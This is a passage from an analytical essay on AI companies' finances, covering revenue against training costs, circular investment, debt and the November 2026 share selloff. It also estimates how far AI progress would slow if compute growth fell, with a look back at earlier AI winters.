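Amodei has also argued that a lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he described a lab that trains a model in one year and sells it in the next. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much to train as the last. For simplicity, he left out the cost of running the models.

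| Year | Revenue from the model on sale | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

If each model earns m times what it cost, and the next costs g times as much, then

result for the year = (m − g) × cost of the model on sale

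The lab loses money as long as g is larger than m, even though every model makes a profit. If it stopped after the $10 billion model and that model earned $20 billion, the lab would have made a profit of $11.1 billion overall. But if the last model earned less than $8.9 billion, the lab would have lost money overall, even though the two earlier models each earned twice what they cost. In this example, the latest model always accounts for about 90% of everything the lab has spent on training.

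In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), Epoch AI examined whether GPT-5 earned back its development costs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began replacing it about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that the model brought in around $6 billion in that time, with about $3 billion left after running costs. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. By these estimates, GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run but didn't repay its development costs before newer models took over.

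Epoch AI had to piece these numbers together from press reports, but the leaked accounts suggest much the same. In 2025, OpenAI had $5.6 billion left after the cost of revenue, less than the $7.8 billion it spent on research and development in 2024. Sales and marketing cost $5.7 billion in 2025, which left nothing to repay research from any year.

Anthropic did much better in the first half of 2026. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it had about $10.8 billion left. That was almost as much as the $12.65 billion it spent on everything in 2025, when it did much of the work on the models it was now selling. Amodei's description therefore appears to be right for Anthropic in early 2026 but wrong for OpenAI in 2025.

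Both tests depend on deciding which research belongs to which model, but labs run many experiments that lead to no product, and one result can improve several later models. The results also depend on the period chosen. Anthropic's first half coincided with the surge in Claude Code, but in the third quarter its compute costs rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which counts against the claim, sometimes made in the labs' defense, that a lab could become very profitable at any time by no longer training new models. Customers would start leaving within months, so part of what accountants call research is a cost of keeping existing sales. When OnlyCFO treats 50% of Anthropic's research and development as a cost of serving customers, the margin for the first half of the year falls from 85% to about 55%. OnlyCFO acknowledges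 that the 50% figure is arbitrary.

The labs would be much safer financially if they all stopped training new models at once, because the lab with the best model would then lose customers only to open-weight developers.

### Revenue that circulates

The Bank for International Settlements calculates that more than half the money invested in AI companies from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies, according to The Week. When a lab uses such an investment to rent the investor's chips, the investor books the payment as revenue.

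OpenAI's accounts show that this inflates Microsoft's sales more than OpenAI's. In 2025, OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank, a Japanese company that is also a large investor in it. Together that was about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion that year, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Even if all of that revenue had gone to Microsoft, at least $4.1 billion would have had to come from investors or savings. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its total costs that year. If it covered the same share of every bill, investors and savings paid about $10.6 billion of Microsoft's charges.

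Anthropic's revenue is less circular than press reports suggest when they attribute "almost half" of it to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that more than 40% of revenue comes through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, where other businesses buy access to Claude. No single customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the three companies together can't have supplied more than 30%, and may have supplied far less. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each of them.

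A less direct form of circular funding may be a greater threat. Anthropic has disclosed that a significant portion of its customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. A start-up that raises $50 million and spends $20 million of it on Claude is an outside customer by any accounting rule, and its programmers may get good value from the model. But it can keep paying only until the $50 million runs out, unless it finds customers of its own or raises more.

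## How a revenue shortfall would cut spending

AI companies can spend more than they earn as long as somebody else covers the difference. If revenue falls short, they first use up their own cash, then borrow more, and cut spending when lenders refuse or charge too much. How soon a company reaches that point depends mostly on how much it earns from other products.

### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers pay for data centres first out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs. Epoch AI compared this cash flow with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter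 of 2026.

At three of the five companies, it has. IT-Online reports the latest free cash flow figures (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) from the research firm GlobalData. The figures cover different periods for different companies, so adding them up wouldn't give a meaningful total.

| Company | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $13.8 billion |
| Alphabet | –$4.8 billion |
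| Oracle | –$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | –$61.8 billion |

Alphabet had a surplus of $48.7 billion a year earlier. Its capital expenditure has since more than doubled.

If the hyperscalers' spending and operating cash flow started out equal and kept growing at Epoch AI's rates, outsiders would have to supply 28% of the spending after one year and 48% after two. Epoch AI cautions that these are simple extrapolations, which leave out whatever revenue the new data centres eventually bring. At the same rates, hyperscalers that spent only their operating cash could still increase their spending by 23% a year, so losing outside money would slow their building sharply without stopping it.

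Outside money comes from selling shares and from borrowing. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in its 2026 fiscal year. Oracle's bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its older software business, while other lenders have a claim on a single project. They may lend to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows, say, $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre and repays the loan out of rent. The hyperscaler that rents the data centre can often keep the loan off its own books. But if its lease ends before the loan is repaid, the lenders have to find another tenant for the building and its ageing chips.

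Trouble often starts when a loan comes due and the borrower has to refinance it with a new one. By then, lenders can see whether the revenue has arrived, and they may demand a higher return if it hasn't. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus needed sales of $3.2 billion a year to earn a 10% return, and would need $4.2 billion to earn 18%. A builder that can't expect another billion dollars a year from customers will cancel its next campus and the chips for it. The chipmaker then has less to invest in labs and neoclouds, which will rent and build less.

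### Who has to stop first

Neoclouds are the most exposed, because they borrow heavily, depend on a few large customers and have no other business to support them. To save money, a hyperscaler can also stop renting from neoclouds before it stops building its own data centers. In early November, Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

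One firm's failure can cause others. *The AI investment race* models a distressed firm that has to sell specialised equipment quickly, and the more debt there is, the further the price falls. The firm's failure can also spread through the industry's network of loans and shareholdings, especially if a few firms are at its centre.

A hypothetical lab expects $50 billion in revenue. It spends $15 billion on serving customers and $15 billion on staff and everything else, and it wants $50 billion of compute for research and training, so investors have to supply the missing $30 billion. If revenue is 20% lower than expected, serving costs also fall by 20%. The table shows how much research compute the lab can then afford.

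| | Investors supply $30 billion | Investors supply nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $50 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue of $40 billion | $43 billion | $13 billion |

The shortfall cuts research compute by 14% if investors keep funding the lab. Losing their funding forces a 60% cut even if all the expected revenue arrives. Disappointing revenue therefore reduces research compute mainly by leading investors to stop funding the lab, which they can also do for reasons unrelated to revenue.

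A revenue shortfall may take a while to shrink training runs. The lab is still paying for compute under long contracts, and its researchers can use whatever customers don't. For a few months, the shortfall could even leave more compute for training. The runs shrink when the contracts end or the lab can no longer pay.

Hyperscalers can keep building the longest if revenue falls short. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes the largest investments coming directly from big, profitable companies as a new development. GlobalData analyst Murthy Grandhi lists other things hyperscalers could cut to save cash, including dividends, share buybacks and staff. A neocloud has to stop building when it can't borrow, but Microsoft can continue until its managers decide that more data centres aren't worth the money. That decision would slow scaling far more than a neocloud's bankruptcy,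 because hyperscalers do most of the spending.

### November 2026

AI shares had been falling since 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, set a record. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed ballot measures against data centres. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that AI shares plunged two days later, with an index of chip companies falling as much as 11.2% during the day. CoreWeave was down 12% and Amazon 2.5%.

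The wider market had recovered most of the loss within a week. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* that CoreWeave rose by 24.7%. The company had just raised its 2026 revenue forecast to $13.0–13.3 billion, according to *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026) on the German investor site AktienCheck.

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the public offering raised $81.3 billion and a private sale another $26 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 18 times the company's revenue run rate of $81 billion.

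About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders, which left roughly $105 billion for Anthropic before fees. That would cover the $69.8 billion of compute commitments due within a year even if customers paid nothing. So outside money was still available in November, at least to the lab with the strongest sales, though some of it came from suppliers. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD among the buyers in the private sale.

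Investors' optimism lasted about a day. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, erasing the last of its gains for the year, according to The Standard (2026). On 25 November Anthropic traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offering price, and the chip index stood more than 43% below its June record, CNA (2026) reported. Shares in OpenAI's backer SoftBank fell 14% in a day, partly because investors feared that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money. Anthropic keeps the cash it has raised whatever happens to its share price, but OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

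The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and receives every payment, so it rises when the price falls. The higher yield doesn't change CoreWeave's interest payments on those bonds, but it is a guide to what new lenders would charge. It was about 13 percentage points above the roughly 5% that the American government was paying on ten-year bonds. If lenders expected to get back 40 cents of each dollar after a default, that gap would compensate them for roughly a one-in-six chance of default each year. Lenders also want a reward for bearing the risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than that.

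CoreWeave still obtained a loan of about $4.3 billion to build capacity for Meta, and AktienCheck cites reports that it closed the deal early. Lenders who have doubts about CoreWeave may be willing to rely on a contract with Meta. If other lenders do the same, neoclouds will keep building for financially strong customers and give up on data centres that don't have a tenant yet.

The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached record highs. Alphabet's record is much less alarming than it sounds, because even a record cost can still be low when a company makes tens of billions of dollars in profit.

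The market then turned again, and by 1 December the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, had risen for three days in a row, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026). CoreWeave's share price rose from $47.96 on Monday 30 November to $54.62 on Thursday. On Friday it fell by 12.23%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026), returning almost exactly to Monday's price.

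### Five explanations for the fall

Journalists and analysts blamed the elections, interest rates, Nvidia's leadership, debt and doubts about returns. Only the last is directly about whether AI earns enough.

The elections threatened data centre construction, and analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually bullish analyst, moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Limits on construction could slow scaling even if customers were very satisfied with AI. They reflect the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours, which count against AI's social value, but they aren't evidence that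 users gain little from AI.

Limits on construction should by themselves help companies that already own data centres, because scarce capacity rents for more. CoreWeave owns many, but its shares fell much more than Amazon's, so investors were probably also worried about how it would pay for its growth. The elections also can't easily explain the timing. AI shares began to fall in early October, before the vote, and shares fell again after 10 November, by which time the wider market had nearly made up its losses from election week.

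Interest rates rose late in the summer, and investors expected another increase on 9 December, according to AktienCheck. Higher rates can lower share prices even if AI is as useful as before. But an increase of one percentage point reduces the present value of a profit ten years away by only about 9%, far too little to explain a 43% fall in chip shares. The same increase can still seriously harm a neocloud that has to refinance.

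If Nvidia's chief executive left, it would matter to Nvidia and perhaps to the firms that depend on it for money as well as chips, but it would not affect whether a law firm gains from using Claude.

Debt gives companies less time to earn a return on AI, though it doesn't make AI less valuable. If customers need ten years to reorganise their work around AI, Microsoft can probably wait, but CoreWeave has to repay or refinance its 2031 bonds in five years. The European Central Bank has warned that AI companies' mutual commitments and shareholdings make it hard to see who owes what. Investors who can't tell which borrowers are sound may sell their holdings in all of them.

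That leaves doubts about returns. Steve Sostick, an analyst at the broker Interactive Brokers, said investors had begun to question whether companies were spending the money wisely, which they hadn't really done before. The numbers behind those doubts had been public for months, so what happened in November is better evidence that investors were losing patience than that AI had become less valuable. The doubts also concern the value companies capture, which can be small even if customers gain enormously.

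Up to early December, the damage was mainly to share and bond prices. The effects on construction were still mostly forecasts, and it is too early to say whether labs will train smaller models as a result.

### Good results, lower prices

Some AI shares fell just after the companies raised their forecasts. The server maker Dell raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its shares dropped 5.7% on 25 November. Shares in its rival HPE dropped 16.3% after it raised its revenue forecast. Both stocks had risen a great deal earlier in the year, and Dell's shares were still worth more than twice their January price.

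If a company's forecast profit rises by 10% and its share price falls by 30%, investors are paying 36% less for each dollar of forecast profit. They may have been paying too much before, or they may expect the profits to stop after the period the forecast covers. A forecast usually covers the next year or so, but most of a share's value comes from later years.

Suppliers' rising forecasts are also weak evidence that AI is profitable. Dell sells servers to companies that are building data centres, so its sales depend on how much those companies are spending now. Telecoms equipment makers could have reported strong sales in 1999 for the same reason. Anthropic's revenue is a closer measure of what final customers will pay, and its run rate rose by $10 billion in October. That growth is better evidence against the pessimists than Dell's sales or forecasts, although some of Anthropic's customers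 depend on venture capital.

### Two attempts to model the boom

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) sets out how to tell whether AI is in a bubble. It defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash can't justify. Investors may knowingly pay for it if they expect to sell at a higher price later, but the bubble then has to keep growing. If it has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year and investors want an average return of 10% a year, it must grow by 37.5% each year it survives.

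Wang and Chen propose five steps for detecting a bubble. Researchers would measure how much each company depends on AI, estimate the company's worth from its expected cash flow, test whether its price is growing explosively, measure hype and share sales, and check whether AI revenue covers the cost of the equipment. They would do this separately for chips, cloud services, data centres, models and applications, because one layer can have a bubble while another doesn't.

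They concluded in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in places. They see the greatest risk in highly valued private labs, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres, and more support for the large listed companies that sell infrastructure. They based this conclusion on existing evidence. They designed tests but did not run them, and they present no new estimates.

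Wang and Chen also acknowledge that when a price exceeds the calculated value, none of the tests can establish whether investors or the calculation is wrong. For the same reason, share prices in November can't establish whether Wang and Chen's verdict was right. They do show that large, real revenues don't protect shareholders from a fall, since chip shares fell at least as far from their peak as Alphabet's did.

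Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, try to show how a boom can end without any outside shock. Their model of a single market has three equations:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Here u is the size of the market, and b, c, d and r are fixed rates. The key parameter, α, sets how quickly supply meets demand and how strongly the resulting sales attract investment. Because investment takes time to turn into supply, firms with a high α are still adding capacity after they have met most of the demand. They then cut investment, capacity wears out, demand recovers, and the cycle repeats.

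With Roman and Bertolotti's values, the market dies out if α is below 0.001, settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and goes through booms and busts forever if α is higher.

They then link ten technologies, so that demand for one increases demand for those linked to it, much as demand for chatbots increases demand for chips. These links make the markets less stable. Even at α = 0.001, making the links five times stronger turns a steady market into irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapses to zero. A network with a few dominant hubs becomes unstable sooner, which is worrying for an industry that buys most of its chips from one company.

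Roman and Bertolotti rightly present their result as a possibility. They chose their numbers to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not fit them to AI. They mainly compare the model's output with 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that speculators bought heavily in 2021. The resemblance is only visual, and many other models can produce similarly jagged lines.

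The demand equation also fits AI poorly. It assumes that consumption reduces demand for a while, but Anthropic's existing customers have sharply increased their spending, so using AI seems to have made them want more of it. The model also leaves out debt and cash reserves, which largely determine who has to stop investing first. It is useful mainly for showing that a delay between investing and selling can be enough to cause a bust.

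### Why spending might continue at a loss

Companies that are losing money on AI may still have good reasons to keep spending, the most important being rivalry. In a textbook contest for a fixed prize, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If five firms compete for future profits of $1 trillion, each does best by spending $160 billion. Its one-in-five chance of winning is then worth $200 billion, so it expects to gain $40 billion. If it alone halved its spending, its chance would drop to one in nine and its expected gain to $31 billion.

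No firm wants to cut back first, even though all five would be better off if they halved their spending together. Past losses don't affect this choice, because a firm can't recover them whatever it does next. The waste is greatest when lower prices attract few extra customers, since new capacity then mostly takes sales from rivals. In *The AI investment race*, investment in this case reaches about three times the efficient level, twice as high as in the main calibration.

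Competing firms would still spend less if they expected AI to be worth less. If they come to expect a prize of $500 billion, each will spend $80 billion instead of $160 billion. A bad year may not change what they hope to earn in 2035, but if evidence showed that customers would never pay much, all the firms would cut spending at once. In the model in *The AI investment race*, too, the boom can last only if the technology is very productive.

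A government that fears falling behind a rival may pay for compute that would never earn a commercial return. GlobalData describes the United States as supporting AI infrastructure through policy and strategic investment, and China as promoting its own chips and models. But such support is not a promise to repay lenders. CoreWeave's lenders would not have wanted nearly 18% if they had expected a rescue. The elections also showed that American politics can lead to restrictions on data centres as well as support for them.

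Some founders can also ignore their shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can keep building after other shareholders have lost faith. Anthropic's seven co-founders own much smaller stakes in their company. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) values those stakes at more than $18 billion each, or roughly 9% of the company in total. The co-founders would therefore need shares with extra votes to have the same freedom.

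Zuckerberg's control protects Meta's spending as long as advertising pays for it. But a founder's voting control doesn't extend to lenders, so a company that has to borrow to build can still run out of money.

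## How far AI progress would slow with less compute

A lab that can't pay for more chips still has its existing ones, and its researchers keep finding ways to get more out of them. So progress would slow but not stop at once. How much it slowed would depend on how much of past progress came from more compute, and on whether methods can keep improving when compute doesn't grow.

### Effective compute

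Forecasters combine the two sources of progress in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency triples, a lab's chips can do what three times as many did before. Better training data counts as well as better algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes efficiency grow almost threefold a year. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold. Each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor tends to bring a similar gain in capability, so the way to compare two rates of progress is to compare their logarithms:

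log 3 ÷ log 15 = 0.41

If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling, progress would continue at 41% of its former pace, so gains that used to take one year would take about two and a half.

A lab with a flat budget would do somewhat better, because hardware gets cheaper. Under Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, hardware improves 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, which is 56% of the former pace.

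An outright cut in compute also delays progress. The hypothetical lab that lost its investors had to reduce its research compute by 60%. If efficiency tripled each year, the lab would need about ten months to regain its previous effective compute.

### How fast efficiency improves

Higher estimates of efficiency gains make compute look less important. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training method but differ in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods, and estimated a sixfold gain in efficiency a year.

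Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates of algorithmic progress, whose error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though he says these numbers could change from one day to the next. The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year.

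| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Pace left if compute stops growing | Pace left if compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 41% | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 53% | 65% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 59% | 69% |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 65% | 74% |

The bottom row is too optimistic for this purpose because MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One way to catch up is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation can't improve the best model unless someone trains a better teacher. The fuller version of the post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, states that it isn't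 about progress at the frontier. Its results also range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability.

Ho and colleagues' data provide a rough check on the other rows. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, or 54% of that. This is close to the table's 53% partly because both figures depend on the same estimate of how much compute improves capability. That estimate is based on only 12 Llama models, and the fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the leading models' pace.

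Efficiency gains also cost money. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of them, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A lab that had to cut its compute would probably cut this spending too.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

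In one study, researchers removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about eight times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data increased it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they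 could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

On this account, most of the gains that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a couple whose benefits grew as labs used more compute. If compute stopped growing, those benefits would stop growing too. In the extreme case, only the remaining 12% of a threefold yearly gain would continue, and progress would fall to about 5% of its former pace.

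That is surely too low, because a new method can bring a large gain at a fixed scale. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, which is more than half of its later advantage on a log scale. Researchers who expected no more compute would still have had good reason to invent it.

The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute heroic. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their study covers no inventions after 2023. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

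Scarce compute would also make good methods harder to find, because labs limited to small experiments would keep some bad ideas and reject some good ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Conversely, Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same training became very important for larger models.

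### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments. In their model,

growth rate of efficiency = constant × E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute used for experiments, A is the efficiency reached so far, and λ and β are fixed positive numbers. More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into steady growth too, at a rate proportional to the growth of E. Halving the growth of compute therefore eventually halves the growth of efficiency, and with it the growth of time horizons.

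Suppose β is 1 and compute stops growing when efficiency is on pace to triple in a year. By the same equation, efficiency would then rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Progress would start at 41% of its pace before the freeze and fall to about 11% by the third year. The simple calculation of effective compute leaves out this decline.

Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast is less drastic. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Easier milestones are delayed less because labs make more of the progress towards them before the slowdown begins.

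To test the theoretical model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute in roughly the way the theory requires, but levelled off slightly among the largest models. If the levelling off is real, AI would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. With human researchers added to the theoretical model, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of time horizons by 45%, compared with 50% without them.

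The forecast's dates already look doubtful because it relies on time horizons doubling every seven months, and METR's later estimates are much faster. If time horizons sped up without a matching acceleration in compute, the two aren't strictly proportional, and a slowdown in compute might slow progress less than forecast. On the other hand, OpenAI's projections assume that the company's plans succeed, and a revenue shortfall could cut compute earlier and much more deeply.

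### How other forecasters treat a funding slowdown

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. In "progress stalls", possible causes include a significant drop in investment, diminishing returns, a shortage of compute or other inputs, and a lack of breakthroughs. In "progress slows", investors see lower returns, labs scale up more slowly, and AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that still can't robustly learn new skills. If progress instead continues at the recent rate, they can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. The report describes all four scenarios as plausible but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

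Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute will grow more slowly even without a crash. Investors facing uncertain returns would rather pay for a series of tenfold increases than a single thousandfold increase, because they can stop after any step. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows for slower growth in chips, investment and energy. This slows the AI progress it forecasts, while AI's help with research speeds it up. In some simulations, AI systems that have taken over all AI research improve themselves to superintelligence within months, but in others their progress stalls until they get more compute.

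Thomas Kwa expects a slowdown to matter less. In his model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then drops to twofold a year and slowly declines towards 1.25-fold. In the median case, AI still does more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and says its inputs are basically educated guesses.

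He thinks superhuman AI researchers would arrive by 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or three things happen together: growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and labs run out of new things worth spending on. A funding crash could slow that growth well before 2030. It wouldn't stop researchers from finding a better architecture, though it might make one harder to recognise. His model is therefore good evidence that progress could survive a gradual slowdown in compute and staff growth, but weak evidence about what would happen after a funding crash in 2027.

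### Whether AI can make up for lost compute

Kwa's model relies on AI doing more and more of the research. It calculates research output as

output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI does and C is compute. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which is like having twice as many researchers. Kwa assumes that AI did between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026.

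If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, which are within his ranges, halving compute lowers research output by 38%. To make up the difference, a lab would need the equivalent of 11 times as many researchers. If AI already did half of the tasks, it would have to do about 96% of them to make up the difference. AI might eventually do that much, but a lab that lost its funding next year could not count on it.

The labs' own figures don't show how much AI is already speeding up research. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal, unexplained figure of threefold for improvements made after pre-training. Many AI researchers say that AI speeds up their work, but such impressions can be badly wrong.

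Ho and colleagues found that models' capabilities, as measured by test results, had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Reasoning models probably caused the speedup. People invented those models, so the speedup isn't evidence that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. The method also often detects an acceleration in simulated data that contain none.

Some researchers expect a self-sustaining loop, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without more compute. In the usual model, this happens if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's author notes that many of them assume a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and that his tenfold guess would make a loop more likely. But some of the gains these estimates attribute to research may have come from using old inventions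 at larger scale. On balance, he now considers a loop less likely than he used to, though he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in a year.

How far progress would slow depends heavily on how much AI research relies on large experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated from limited data how well research labour can replace compute. In its baseline model, labour replaces compute easily. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, which would mean that additional researchers, human or AI, could achieve almost nothing without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

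AI systems that do research also need chips. A lab with a fixed supply would have to take those chips from experiments, training or paying customers. It could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, as the AI Futures Project suggests labs will do once AI labour is abundant. AI could therefore reduce a slowdown, but there is little evidence yet that it could prevent one. In a survey reported by the International AI Safety Report, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that two years in the near future would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave an 8% chance.

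### Slower scaling and the end of scaling

At the recent rate, the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold every 17 months. If budgets stayed flat and hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, the same growth would take almost six years. Investors who had paid for the faster rate would be very unhappy, but labs would still be improving AI by training larger models. The scaling paradigm would end only if more compute stopped making models better or another approach got better results from the same chips, and a shortage of money causes neither.

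If compute grew slowly, some progress could be delayed rather than lost. Some methods show their full value only at large scale, so researchers might invent methods whose value they couldn't yet measure. Once compute became cheap enough to test them properly, progress could speed up again without a new boom in spending.

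## What survived earlier collapses in funding

AI research has lost funding before, in periods known as AI winters. Writers usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Neural networks, the basis of today's frontier models, were out of favour for much of both, but a few people kept working on them. The claim that research would survive a crash now rests partly on this history.

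### The 1970s

The founders of AI promised a great deal. In 1960 Herbert Simon declared that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years" (quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM).

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the military, supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, according to a report cited in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). In the 1960s most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or a commitment to particular results.

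The programs solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. Thirty yes-or-no choices produce about a billion combinations, and each further choice doubles the number. Researchers realised that many of the central problems in AI grew in this way, so faster computers alone would not make the early methods work.

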